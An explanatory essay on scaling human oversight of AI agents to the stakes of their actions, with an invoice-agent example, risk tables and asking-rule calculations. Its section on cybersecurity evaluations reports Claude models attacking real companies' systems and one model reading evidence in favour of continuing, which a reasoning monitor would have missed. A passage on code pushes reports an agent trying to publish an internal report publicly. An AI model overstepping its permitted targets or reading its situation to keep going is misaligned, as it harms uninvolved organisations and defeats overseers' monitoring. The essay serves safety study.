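# Matching human oversight of AI agents to the stakes of their actions

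## What does it mean for a person to oversee an AI agent?

Human oversight of AI agents covers what people do to direct, watch, correct and stop AI systems that act on their behalf. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. A chatbot only returns text, so a reader can ignore a wrong answer, but an agent's payment to the wrong account may have left the bank before anyone looks at it. People hand work to agents because agents can take many actions with nobody present, which also makes it hard to say what the person in charge should be doing.

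### How an agent works

An agent starts with a goal, usually a few sentences of plain language from the person or organisation it works for. A language model, the kind of AI system that produces text, turns the goal into a plan and then into a first step, written as a call to a tool, such as one that searches a mailbox or runs a program. Ordinary software carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which uses it to produce the next step. This cycle repeats until the model outputs that the job is finished, or until a limit on time or cost ends the run. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) finds the same cycle in early research systems such as ReAct, which alternated written reasoning with actions and observations.

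Suppose a company receives 1,000 invoices a month, wants every valid one paid on time, and uses an agent to pay them. The agent can read invoices, draft payments, send money from the company's account and edit suppliers' bank details in the company's records. For an ordinary invoice, it might open the email, extract the amount, look up the matching order, compare the two, check the account number on file, draft the payment, send it and log the result. If an invoice arrives with a new account number, the agent may also edit the supplier's record, even though nobody specified that step for this case. Sometimes that is right, because suppliers do change banks, but fraudsters also send invoices with new account numbers.

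Older payment software would have followed whatever branch a programmer had written for a mismatch. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) write in *Agent-Native Applications* that explicit code largely limits what a conventional program will do, while an agent proposes actions from a range that depends on context and includes rare, unsafe ones that designers cannot easily foresee.

The model is only one part of what a person oversees. Zhu and Cai write the whole system as S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model. H is the harness, the software around the model that holds its instructions, tools, permissions and approval gates. E is the environment, here the mailbox, the company's records and the bank. U is the user or institution that delegates authority to the agent. However clever the model is, it can lose money only if it has access to the bank, and with full access even a mediocre model can lose a lot.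 The formula does not include the suppliers, who never delegated anything to the agent but suffer if it fails to pay them. Zhu and Cai argue that people in this position need their own channels for complaint and remedy.

### Where a person can act

Before the agent starts, a person writes its instructions, chooses which tools and accounts it can reach, and sets limits. She can also ask for a plan and approve it before the agent acts on it. Permissions still hold when the agent fails to follow its instructions. For example, if it tries to pay more than €5,000 after being told not to, a €5,000 cap at the bank will block the payment.

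While the agent runs, a person can answer approval requests, in which the agent pauses and asks her to allow or refuse one action or plan. Some products also let her edit the proposed action. She can also watch the agent's activity, redirect it or stop it. OpenAI combined several of these controls in Operator, its web-browsing agent. Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user's active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. If the manager halts the invoice agent at noon, the drafts remain drafts, but the morning's payments have gone out and somebody has to work out which of them were wrong.

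Afterwards, a person can review what happened, undo what she can and change the instructions for next time. Zhu and Cai argue that a check must compare the actual state of the world with the goal, and that asking the same model whether it succeeded is no substitute. For the invoice agent, that means reading the bank statement and the supplier records. The agent's own summary of its day can help her find the relevant entries, but it is poor evidence by itself.

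### In the loop, on the loop and in advance

A person is in the loop when she must approve an action before it happens. She is on the loop when the agent acts while she watches and can step in. In a third arrangement, oversight set in advance, she decides before the agent starts what rules and limits it must follow and when it must ask her, and she inspects the results afterwards.

Organizations define "in the loop" differently. Writing about weapons in 2012, Human Rights Watch classed a robot as "in the loop" if it could select targets and use force only on a human command, and as "on the loop" if an operator could override it. In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission defined "in the loop" as a human being able to intervene in every decision cycle of a system. An operator who watches every step and can halt any of them, but doesn't have to approve them, is on the loop by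 the Human Rights Watch definition and arguably in the loop by the European one.

Even with agreed definitions, whether a person is in or on the loop depends on which process is being considered. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. A driver who steers and switches the system on is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the next car.

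The solution, at least for agents, is to apply labels such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" to individual actions and never to a whole system. The same employee can be in the loop for changes to bank details and on the loop for a batch of payments that she can cancel until five o'clock, and she can decide in advance how the agent should read and file invoices.

Oversight set in advance needs the most explaining of the three arrangements because it can look like no oversight at all. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of it. The person in charge writes down four things: the purposes of the work, the boundaries of what the agent may do, the considerations it should weigh where the rules don't settle what to do, and the triggers for referring a matter back to a human. For the invoice agent, these might be to pay valid invoices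 by their due date, to use only one account, to favour small suppliers when cash is short, and to stop and ask whenever a bank detail changes. The agent works within these terms, and the person inspects the record and revises the terms where she finds a gap.

Baum and colleagues present this as a complement to live intervention, because the triggers determine when a human steps back in. They add that written rules count as oversight only if some mechanism makes the agent respond to them, whether through the model's training or through hard limits in the software around it.

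### Where these ideas come from

The study of supervisory control, in which a person directs a machine that handles the details itself, grew out of work on remotely operated mechanical arms. Sheridan recounts in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that experiments had revealed the problems caused by signal delay by 1965. In 1967 he and William Ferrell showed that a person could get around these problems by sending a goal to a computer at the far end, which would manage the movements. This also helped when there was no delay but the arm had to react faster than its operator could. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, applied the idea to undersea vehicles and divided the work between person and computer into ten levels of automation. At level one the person makes all the decisions. At level five the computer carries out its chosen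 action if the person approves, at six it allows time for a veto, at seven it acts and then reports, and at ten it acts without regard to the person. In 2000 Sheridan and two colleagues refined the scale by treating information gathering, analysis, decision and action separately, so that one system can have a different level for each. For example, an invoice agent could read at level ten and send money at level five. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, described the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. Only monitoring and intervening take place while the machine runs. The same workshop report acknowledged that engineers knew little about how errors arise between the person and the computer.

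"Human in the loop" comes from weapons engineering. *Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) traces its first distinct printed use to a 1958 report of the US Naval Research Laboratory. Engineers of that period treated the person as a component of a control system, and two of them wrote in 1954 that his task should ideally be "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier". In AI policy, the phrase later became a promise of safety. A 2024 White House framework forbade US agencies to use AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decisions on nuclear weapons, and the EU AI Act made human oversight a central safeguard for high-risk systems. Meanwhile, military officials were moving away from keeping a human in the loop. DiNapoli quotes a US general who told senators in 2020 that some systems had to go from "in" to "on" the loop to keep up with events, and the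 Pentagon's AI chief, who doubted in 2024 that a human could stay in the loop for every autonomous decision. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) accuses policymakers of adopting "on the loop" to move people further from the systems. DiNapoli wants the US Defense Department to drop these terms, partly because they set no standard for what the human contributes and partly because they hide the people who design and configure a system. Naming the action a person oversees clarifies where the loop runs but still sets no standard for the person's contribution, since someone who clicks "approve" without reading is still in the loop.

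### Why nobody can approve every step

By December 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Luo and Leon-Garcia cite a 25-hour run of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and work by Anthropic's Claude Code that lasted several days with the help of stored notes and automatic tests. Agents were much less capable in the first results on WebArena, a test of tasks on realistic websites, where the best agent built on GPT-4 completed 14.41% of tasks and people completed 78.24%.

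An agent's ability to complete longer tasks does not mean it can safely go unwatched for longer, because it still makes plenty of mistakes that a person would need to catch. The most common measure of this ability is the "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system completes half the time. It does not measure how long the agent can run unattended. Zhu and Cai point out that the test tasks are comparatively clean and that many uses demand a success rate far above half. They also cite τ-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, in which agents that sometimes succeeded were much less reliable when they had to succeed on every repeated attempt.

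Having a person approve everything an agent does can take as long as doing the work without it. Suppose, using invented but modest figures, that the agent takes ten actions per invoice, or 10,000 a month, and that a clerk needs 30 seconds to check each one carefully. Approving them all takes about 83 hours a month. If she needs five minutes to process an invoice by hand, doing the whole job without the agent also takes about 83 hours, so the company saves no time. If she approves only the 1,000 outgoing payments, the time falls to a little over eight hours. If she approves only changes to bank details, and there are 20 a month, she can spend five minutes on each, perhaps phoning the supplier, and finish in under two hours.

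Baum and colleagues make the same point with an agent that handles a professor's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If the professor had to approve each item, she would be back to making every decision herself, which is what she wanted to escape. They also argue that item-by-item review can miss harm even when the reviewer is careful. Their agent has a good reason each time it declines a meeting (the slot is taken, the topic is minor), but over a week most of the people it turns down are students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The professor would reject that pattern, but she couldn't see it in any single refusal. An invoice agent could similarly pay large suppliers early and small ones late without making one improper payment. Baum and colleagues argue from an imagined case and give no figures for how often agents develop such patterns, though the objection about time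 doesn't depend on those figures.

### Three questions to keep apart

If a person cannot approve everything an AI agent does, somebody has to choose which actions she approves. Arguments about oversight tend to confuse three separate questions here. One is how much oversight to keep. Some of the invoice agent's actions may need a person's approval, others may need only someone watching, and others can run on rules and a later inspection. The choice should depend on the stakes, meaning how much harm an action could do if it is wrong, including how severe the harm is, how far it reaches and whether anyone can undo it. For example, changing a bank detail should need more oversight than reading an invoice.

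The quality of oversight is separate from its amount. A company can sensibly require approval for every change to a supplier's bank details, but still get almost no oversight if the approver's screen shows only the supplier's name and a green button. The approver needs the old and new account numbers, the email that prompted the change, and the authority to refuse it.

Oversight can also weaken over time. A clerk who phones every supplier in the first week may have stopped by the sixth month, after a hundred genuine changes in a row. One cause is approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many approval requests. The company may also add ten more agents without hiring more clerks, or hand some of the checking to another AI system. All of this can happen while the written rule still requires a human to approve each change.

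## How are the stakes of an agent's action judged?

To match oversight to stakes, a company has to rate an agent's actions before it knows which ones will go wrong. Most rating schemes start with how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it. But an agent that processes invoices can do serious damage through actions that seem minor and reversible, so the company also has to consider how far the effects reach, how sensitive the data is, whether the harm falls on people who never agreed to it, and how long a mistake would go unnoticed.

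### The components of stakes

Severity is the size of the harm if the action is wrong. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) gives examples ranging from a typo in an email to a large transfer to the wrong party. The kind of action is a poor guide to how severe a mistake will be. Setting a reminder is one of the mildest things an agent can do, but when OpenAI tried Operator on 100 everyday tasks, one of the five mistakes it classed as irreversible or possibly severe was a medication reminder set for the wrong date.

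Reversibility is whether someone can undo an action's effects, how fast and at what cost. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and defend software, ranks it first among the properties that limit automation, because it "converts an error into a cost". Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort actions into five classes by how far their effects can be undone. By default, they would let an agent act freely if an action has no effect, and act and then report if someone can restore the earlier state exactly. If the effects can only be compensated for, the agent should ask or draw on a budget that a person approved beforehand. If recovery is hard, it should ask every time, and it should never take irreversible actions on its own authority.

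An earlier state can be restored exactly only if someone recorded it in full, whoever restores it already has the authority to do so, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change in the meantime. A message on a public website fails the last condition within minutes, even though its owner can still delete it. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that reversibility also can't replace severity when judging stakes. A supplier paid two months late loses little money, but it may have missed its own payroll while waiting.

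Reach is how many people, accounts and systems an action affects. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which grades agents' actions by their consequences, separates effects on the user's own files from effects on another person, an outside address or something several people share. Its grades also depend on whether an action gives someone standing access, which does no harm in itself but makes later misuse possible.

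Sensitive data raises the stakes even when an agent changes nothing, because restoring a backup can't undo a leak. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) judge an agent that only reads to be safer, based on its type of action alone, than one that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval. They add that the sensitivity of what the agent reads can change that assessment considerably. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), rates the risk higher still if the agent has a lasting memory and can carry sensitive data from one session into the next.

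Harm to people who never agreed to the agent's use should be rated separately, because a company will otherwise tend to count only its own losses. For example, if the invoice agent pays a supplier late, the company may even gain a little interest. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists three things that determine which rules apply to an agent: the field it works in, the kind of actions it takes, and whose rights those actions affect.

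Reversibility helps only if someone notices a mistake in time to undo it. If a bank will recall a payment only within 24 hours, a mistaken payment can be reversed if someone checks it the same day, but not at the end of the month. Mistakes that nobody notices also tend to be repeated.

### Risk as probability times severity

The stakes of an action are the consequences if it is wrong, and risk also accounts for how likely that is. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) defines risk as the probability that an agent violates its constraints multiplied by the expected severity of the violation. In an invented example, the invoice agent misfiles one invoice in 50, and each misfiling costs €5 to fix. It also accepts one fraudulent or mistaken change of bank details in every 200 changes, at an average cost of €40,000. The expected loss from filing is 10 cents per invoice, or €100 a month for 1,000 invoices.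 The expected loss from changes of bank details is €200 per change, or €4,000 a month for 20 changes, which is forty times the monthly loss from filing even though the error rate is a quarter as high.

IMDA lists factors that affect how likely an agent is to err and how much harm an error could do. An agent is more likely to err if it plans its own steps, has a complex task, works alongside other agents or comes from an outside supplier whose workings the company can't inspect. Access to external systems increases both the likelihood of error and the potential harm, since it can expose the agent to hostile content and allow data to leak.

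Multiplying probability by cost has weaknesses even when both estimates are good. A one-in-ten chance of losing €100 and a one-in-100,000 chance of losing €1 million both have an expected cost of €10, but a company with €500,000 in the bank would survive only the smaller loss. The probability may also change. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats exposure to adversaries as a separate property of an action. That seems right for the invoice agent, because the one-in-200 estimate no longer holds once a fraudster learns what kind of email gets an account number changed.

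Few companies have numbers like these, so most use tables that rate probability and severity with labels such as low, medium and high. Suppose a probability under 1% is "low", one from 1% to 10% is "medium", and a loss of €1,000 to €100,000 has "medium" severity. An action with a 0.9% chance of losing €90,000 then has low probability and medium severity, and its expected loss is €810. An action with a 1.1% chance of losing €1,100 is medium on both, but its expected loss is about €12. If a table's ratings never fall as probability or severity rises, it must rate the €12 action at least as high as the €810 one.

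Adding up scores can also give an agent with a few severe risks less supervision than one with several moderate risks. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) rates agents on twelve dimensions with three levels each. If a company gave the levels one, two and three points and added them up, an agent with irreversible effects and full authority over transactions, but the lowest rating on the other ten dimensions, would score 16. A document-editing agent with the middle rating on six dimensions and the lowest on the rest would score 18 and get more supervision. Waghmare and Sufi avoid this by letting the worst applicable effect set the class, and by treating actions unknown to their software as irreversible.

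Finer categories would reduce these errors, but *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) notes that while a coarse grading of reversibility and impact blocks safe actions, a very fine one becomes a burden to maintain. Raters also disagree. When Sufi reviewed a sample from the pair's register of tools, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the register, 67 were higher and six were lower. He accepted most of his ratings in batches from an AI system's suggestions, so this is weak evidence about how often experts would disagree. Many of the differences were about whether outsiders might see the change and who could reverse it. A company rating its own agent would have to settle the same questions.

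### Three schemes in use

IMDA recommends that a person approve an agent's actions in four situations. The first is when the stakes are high, as with editing sensitive data, making final decisions in fields such as healthcare and law, or doing anything that may create liability. The second is when the action is irreversible, such as permanently deleting data, sending a message or making a payment. The third is when the agent behaves unusually, for instance by picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. The fourth is when the action meets a condition the user has set, such as a purchase above a certain amount. Checking for unusual behaviour is useful because nobody has to rate the action beforehand, but it requires a record of what is normal, which a new agent doesn't have. It can also miss a fraudulent invoice, because a competent fraudster will make it look as ordinary as possible.

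In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, which sells business software, turned such criteria into tiers by scoring each type of IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%. The borders between tiers are not entirely clear, since Dayos puts "access requests" in the lowest tier and "permission modifications" in the highest, though granting access usually means modifying a permission.

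OpenAI used severity and ease of reversal to decide which of Operator's three safeguards applied. Purchases, emails and deletions needed the user's confirmation. On sensitive sites, a "watch mode" paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. Operator refused some tasks entirely, including banking transactions and stock trades. In the 100-task trial, which OpenAI ran without these safeguards, Operator made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, eight of which the user could have reversed within minutes. OpenAI estimates that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. In a separate test on 607 tasks, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it, though a user can still approve a mistake when asked. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes how the company extended Operator's controls to a broader product six months later.

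*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scale from 0 to 10 for grading actions that agents had already taken. A model applied it to coding sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. A 0 is a fully reversible action within the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 is harm to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 is company-wide and irreversible harm, such as leaking all of a company's source code. A second scale recorded how explicitly the user had asked for the action, since a deletion that the user ordered is a different failure from one that the agent made unprompted. A single number makes it easy to compare thousands of sessions, but it combines severity, reversibility and reach, so it is hard to say where an irreversible harm to one person would go.

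These schemes would treat the invoice agent very differently. Operator's rules would forbid the agent's main job. IMDA's list, read literally, would require approval for each of the agent's 1,000 monthly payments. Anthropic's examples come from software work and include nothing like a misdirected payment, so the company using the agent would have to write its own examples.

### Rating the invoice agent

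The ratings below are one reasonable set for the invoice agent, assuming that it sends payments in a daily batch, which the clerk can cancel until five o'clock, and that the bank blocks any payment above €5,000.

| Action | Severity | Reversibility | Reach | Data | People who never agreed | Time to notice | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and file an invoice | Low | Full | Company | Moderate | Little effect | Days | Set in advance, with a monthly sample |
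| Draft a payment | Low | Full until sent | Company | Moderate | No effect | Same day | Set in advance |
| Pay to the account on file | Medium | Full until five o'clock, then partial | One supplier | Moderate | Supplier may go unpaid | Days to a month | On the loop |
| Email a supplier its payment history | Medium | None once someone reads it | One outside recipient | High | Supplier's data may leak | Possibly never | In the loop for a new address, otherwise set in advance |
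| Change a supplier's bank details | High | Full for the record, poor for money already sent | All later payments to that supplier | High | Supplier goes unpaid | Weeks | In the loop, with a phone call |

Hsu and colleagues grade twelve classes of action for financial agents, largely by reversibility. They class internal record updates as reversible and moving funds as irreversible. By reversibility alone, paying an invoice needs more oversight than editing a supplier's record. The other components put them in the opposite order. A wrong payment to a known supplier usually involves one invoice, and the supplier has a reason to return or credit the money. The stakes of an edit depend on what later steps will do with it, and a wrong account number diverts every payment until the supplier complains. If the supplier bills €10,000 a month and takes six weeks to complain, the company has sent €15,000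 to a stranger, although correcting the record takes seconds.

Putting payments under human-on-the-loop oversight departs from IMDA's examples. The five o'clock deadline makes this defensible, because a payment that hasn't left the bank is effectively still a draft. If the agent sent money instantly, the rating for payments would have to change.

### Why a list of dangerous tools is not enough

The same tool can be harmless or disastrous depending on what the agent does with it. Requiring approval for every use of a risky tool would be simpler, but it would miss this difference. Programmers "push" code to a shared repository many times a day, which is routine if the repository is private but may leak the company's code if it is public. The automated checker in Anthropic's coding agent therefore looks up whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the push goes ahead. In one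 case inside the company, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the checker blocked it.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that even a mouse click can be high-risk if it confirms something destructive. Waghmare and Sufi found that the stakes of closing a browser tab also vary. In Chrome's test version and in Firefox, reopening the tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box but not from a rich-text editor. In Safari it restored neither, so a single risk label for "close tab" would be wrong in some cases.

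The stakes of an action also depend on what the agent did earlier. Fetching a web page can leak private data the agent has already read, even though it looks like a read-only action. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded test runs to compare two rules. The first required approval for anything other than reading. The second also treated outward requests as irreversible once the agent had read data. Among 29 harmful actions that they could trace to an attack, the first rule would have paused 18 and the second all 29. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the second rule raised the number of approval requests from 1,895 to 1,904. This small increase is more encouraging than the perfect score. All 11 extra catches depended on treating web requests as possible leaks, and the 29 cases were a selection, so the score is weak evidence about new attacks.

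### When the context is misread

A rating also goes wrong if it is based on a false picture of the situation. In four incidents in 2026, Claude models that Anthropic was testing broke into real organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The models were told to attack a fictional target to retrieve a hidden piece of information, and that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. An attack in a sealed simulation has stakes close to zero because it has no victims, but the same steps on the open internet belong near the top of any scale.

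Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one and reached several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company that had no part in the exercise. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped. The two victims that Anthropic initially reached had noticed nothing. The fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

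In July, Anthropic treated these cases mainly as operational failures in which the models had believed their instructions, arguably with good reason. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* revised that account in September. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the record with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the setting was real made the model acknowledge possible harm more often but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, given the same tool results without the history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that favoured continuing, and had pursued the task recklessly. Opus 4.7 failed differently, recognising that the company was real but assuming that it was a permitted target.

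This is a serious problem for any scheme in which the agent rates its own actions, because the ratings may be biased towards letting the task continue. The agent's reasoning can also mislead a separate reviewer. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it concluded from the reasoning that the setting was simulated. Someone other than the agent has to establish the facts on which a rating depends, such as whether a machine can reach the internet or whether a payment system is connected to a real bank.

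### Lowering the stakes instead

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been sealed as intended. A sealed environment makes an attack harmless however the model interprets its situation, and nobody has to monitor the model. Companies can isolate ordinary agents in similar ways, which is often cheaper than paying people to supervise risky actions.

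Narrow permissions are the most direct way to lower the stakes of an agent's actions. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires, and preferably enforcing this through access controls rather than written instructions. If the invoice agent can propose new bank details but cannot save them, the most dangerous action in the table produces only a draft.

Spending caps limit what a mistake can cost. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in another of IMDA's case studies, uses an agent to run its payroll. Each month the human resources director authorises a maximum total transfer, set at base salaries plus a margin, and special hardware blocks anything outside the authorisation. A cap on single payments alone would be much weaker. Under a €5,000 limit per payment, 100 wrong payments of €4,900 would add up to €490,000, so a company also needs a cap on the daily or monthly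 total.

Drafts and dry runs let an agent finish its work before any of it takes effect. *Cordon* (2026) presents software that does this for whole tasks. The agent changes a shadow copy of the files or records, while messages and other outward actions wait in an outbox. The software checks the combined result before releasing it. For the invoice agent, a dry run could show the clerk the day's 50 payments on one page, with the two new account numbers at the top. The shadow copy can't show how the outside world will respond, such as whether a bank will reject a transfer.

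Delaying an action gives people time to cancel it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a delay of perhaps 30 seconds for medium-risk actions. That is enough for a user sitting at the screen, but not for a clerk who checks payments hours later. The delay has to be longer than it takes someone to notice a mistake, and suppliers will wait only so long to be paid.

Undo is the most attractive of these measures, but also the easiest to overrate. In all eight cases in Waghmare and Sufi's experiments where a colleague had edited a file after the agent, restoring a saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased everything the colleague had written since. A method that merged the two versions kept the colleague's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Undo is also rare in research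 on agents that run continuously. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of that research, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

Undoing an action outside a company's own systems usually means taking a second action to offset it, such as requesting a refund. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends deciding in advance which actions a company can offset fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorisation for those it cannot offset. Sent emails and payments to a fraudster who has already emptied the account cannot be offset.

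## When is it worth stopping an agent to ask a person?

An approval request takes up a person's time, and it prevents harm only if the action was wrong and the person notices. Whether to ask therefore depends on how likely the action is to be wrong, how much damage it would do and how likely the reviewer is to catch the error. A short inequality combines these quantities, but they are hard to estimate, especially the probability that a particular action is wrong. Some losses are also so large that an average doesn't describe them properly.

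### The asking rule

Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, and L the loss if a harmful action goes ahead. The reviewer's catch rate, d, is the share of harmful actions that she stops, so asking her saves p × d × L on average. Each request costs c, which is mostly her time. She may also make false stops, meaning that she blocks actions that were in fact fine. If she does this to a share f of the good actions, and each false stop costs b (a late fee, say), then asking pays when

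p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·b

A perfect reviewer catches every error and never makes a false stop, so the condition becomes p > c/L. If her review costs $2, she is worth asking about a possible $100 loss when the chance of error is above 2%. This threshold falls in proportion as the possible loss rises, to 0.02% for $10,000 and 0.0002% for $1 million. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove the equivalent result that an agent should act alone only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − c/L. They also prove that a constant bias in the agent's estimate of that chance, in either direction, raises the expected cost. Their model leaves out the reviewer's own mistakes, which matter a great deal.

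Suppose a company's agent is about to pay a $10,000 invoice, and one such payment in 1,000 is wrong and unrecoverable. The expected loss is $10. If a review costs $2, asking a person is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches more than 20% of bad payments. A perfect reviewer would save the full $10, but one who catches 13.6% of harmful actions, a figure from research on how often people catch agents' mistakes, would save only $1.36. If the reviewer also blocked 5% of good payments at a cost of $20 each, asking would cost about $3, and the reviewer would have to catch 30% of bad payments to break even.

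The company still has a reason to reduce the expected loss, which is $10 per payment, or $10,000 over 1,000 payments. The calculation shows only that having this reviewer check payments is a poor way to do it. She might catch 60% of wrong payments if she took twice as long and had the old and new account numbers side by side, which would save $6 per payment for $4. A program that compares account numbers for a cent per payment would be worthwhile even if it caught only 5% of wrong payments, because it would save 50 cents. The company can also lower the stakes, for instance by holding payments long enough for someone to cancel them.

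### Attention runs out

The catch rate also depends on how often the agent asks. Suppose it takes 100 actions a day. Five are risky, with an expected loss of $100 each, and 95 are routine, with an expected loss of $1 each. If the reviewer sees all 100 and catches 5% of the harmful ones, she prevents about $30 in expected losses a day. If she sees only the five risky actions and catches 17% of the harmful ones, she prevents $85. The catch rates come from research on human reviewers, but the losses are invented.

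At $2 per review, the company spends $200 to save $30 in the first case and $10 to save $85 in the second. The routine actions aren't worth reviewing, since even a perfect reviewer would save only $1 on each. Asking about them also makes the reviewer worse at reviewing the risky actions, where she saves $25 instead of $85. That $60 loss adds about 63 cents to the cost of each of the 95 routine requests, which a company will miss if it counts only her wages.

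*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this problem with 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. A language model scores the risk of the less obvious actions, and those above a threshold go to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to 20%. When that number was 25, the safest policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% when every action was sent.

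As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue, so it isn't evidence about how real people behave. It does show that asking about everything can be less safe as well as more expensive. The best policy still sent most actions to the reviewer because the model was bad at identifying dangerous ones. A company with a better way of identifying them could ask much less often.

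The value of the reviewer's time changes too. *Queue & AI* (2026) measures it by the extra waiting that a request causes for other tasks in the queue. On a quiet morning, a clerk who spends five minutes on a doubtful payment delays nobody, but at the end of the month the same check may hold up fifty other payments. If c is fixed, the agent will ask too rarely on quiet days and too often on busy ones.

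### Act, ask or wait

The reasoning behind the rule is older than language models. In 1999, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applied it to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to open the calendar or draft an appointment. LookOut estimated from the text of a message how likely the user was to want this, then acted, asked or did nothing, depending on which had the highest expected value. Asking usually annoys people less than an unwanted action does, but it is slower than doing what they want.

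The values below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Option | User wants the action | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

With these values, LookOut should do nothing if the chance that the user wants the action is below 25%, ask between 25% and 80%, and act above 80%. If the user is concentrating on something else and a question is worth only 0.5, asking is never the best option, and LookOut should switch from doing nothing to acting at about 56%. Horvitz also found that users spent longer on long messages before they wanted help, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with them.

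LookOut's worst mistake was to open an unwanted window, and doing nothing was nearly always safe. Doing nothing is riskier for an agent that pays invoices, because a payment held until someone answers may arrive late. The person who sets the agent's rules also has to account for the harm that waiting can cause.

Researchers on "learning to defer" train a system to decide which cases to pass to a human expert. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju cite examples from 2018 and 2020. The best cases to pass on are those where the person is more likely than the machine to be right, and these aren't always the cases where the machine is least sure. If an agent is unsure about an invoice in Polish, asking a clerk who can't read Polish achieves little. According to Turan, most of this research assumes that the expert's reliability stays constant. FALCON is an exception because it models fatigue. DeCCaF keeps the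 assumption but accounts for costs and limits the number of cases per expert.

The timing of a question also matters. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) considers a junior agent that can pass a task to a more senior one, and the same calculation applies if the senior is a person. Suppose the senior succeeds 95% of the time, a handover costs $2 and a failure costs $100. If the junior has almost finished, it should hand over when its chance of success falls below 93%. If finishing alone would cost another $5, the threshold rises to 98%. Questions are therefore worth more early in a task, when the answer can still save work.

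### Would the agent want to ask?

A company can force an agent to ask, but it would help if the agent also had a reason to. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies a robot that wants to benefit a human but doesn't know exactly what she values. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action has a 90% chance of being worth $100 to her and a 10% chance of costing her $500. Acting immediately is worth $40 on average. If the robot waits and she always decides correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth $90 on average. The extra $50 is the avoided loss, p × L, as in the asking rule with a perfect reviewer whose time is free. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human decides rationally.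 It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

A human who makes mistakes changes the answer. If she decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth only $20 and the robot does better to act. In this example, she has to be right about 64% of the time, for good and bad actions alike, before waiting is worthwhile. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. They also consider a human whose mistakes are mostly about unimportant choices, and derive the gain from waiting as

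Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C)

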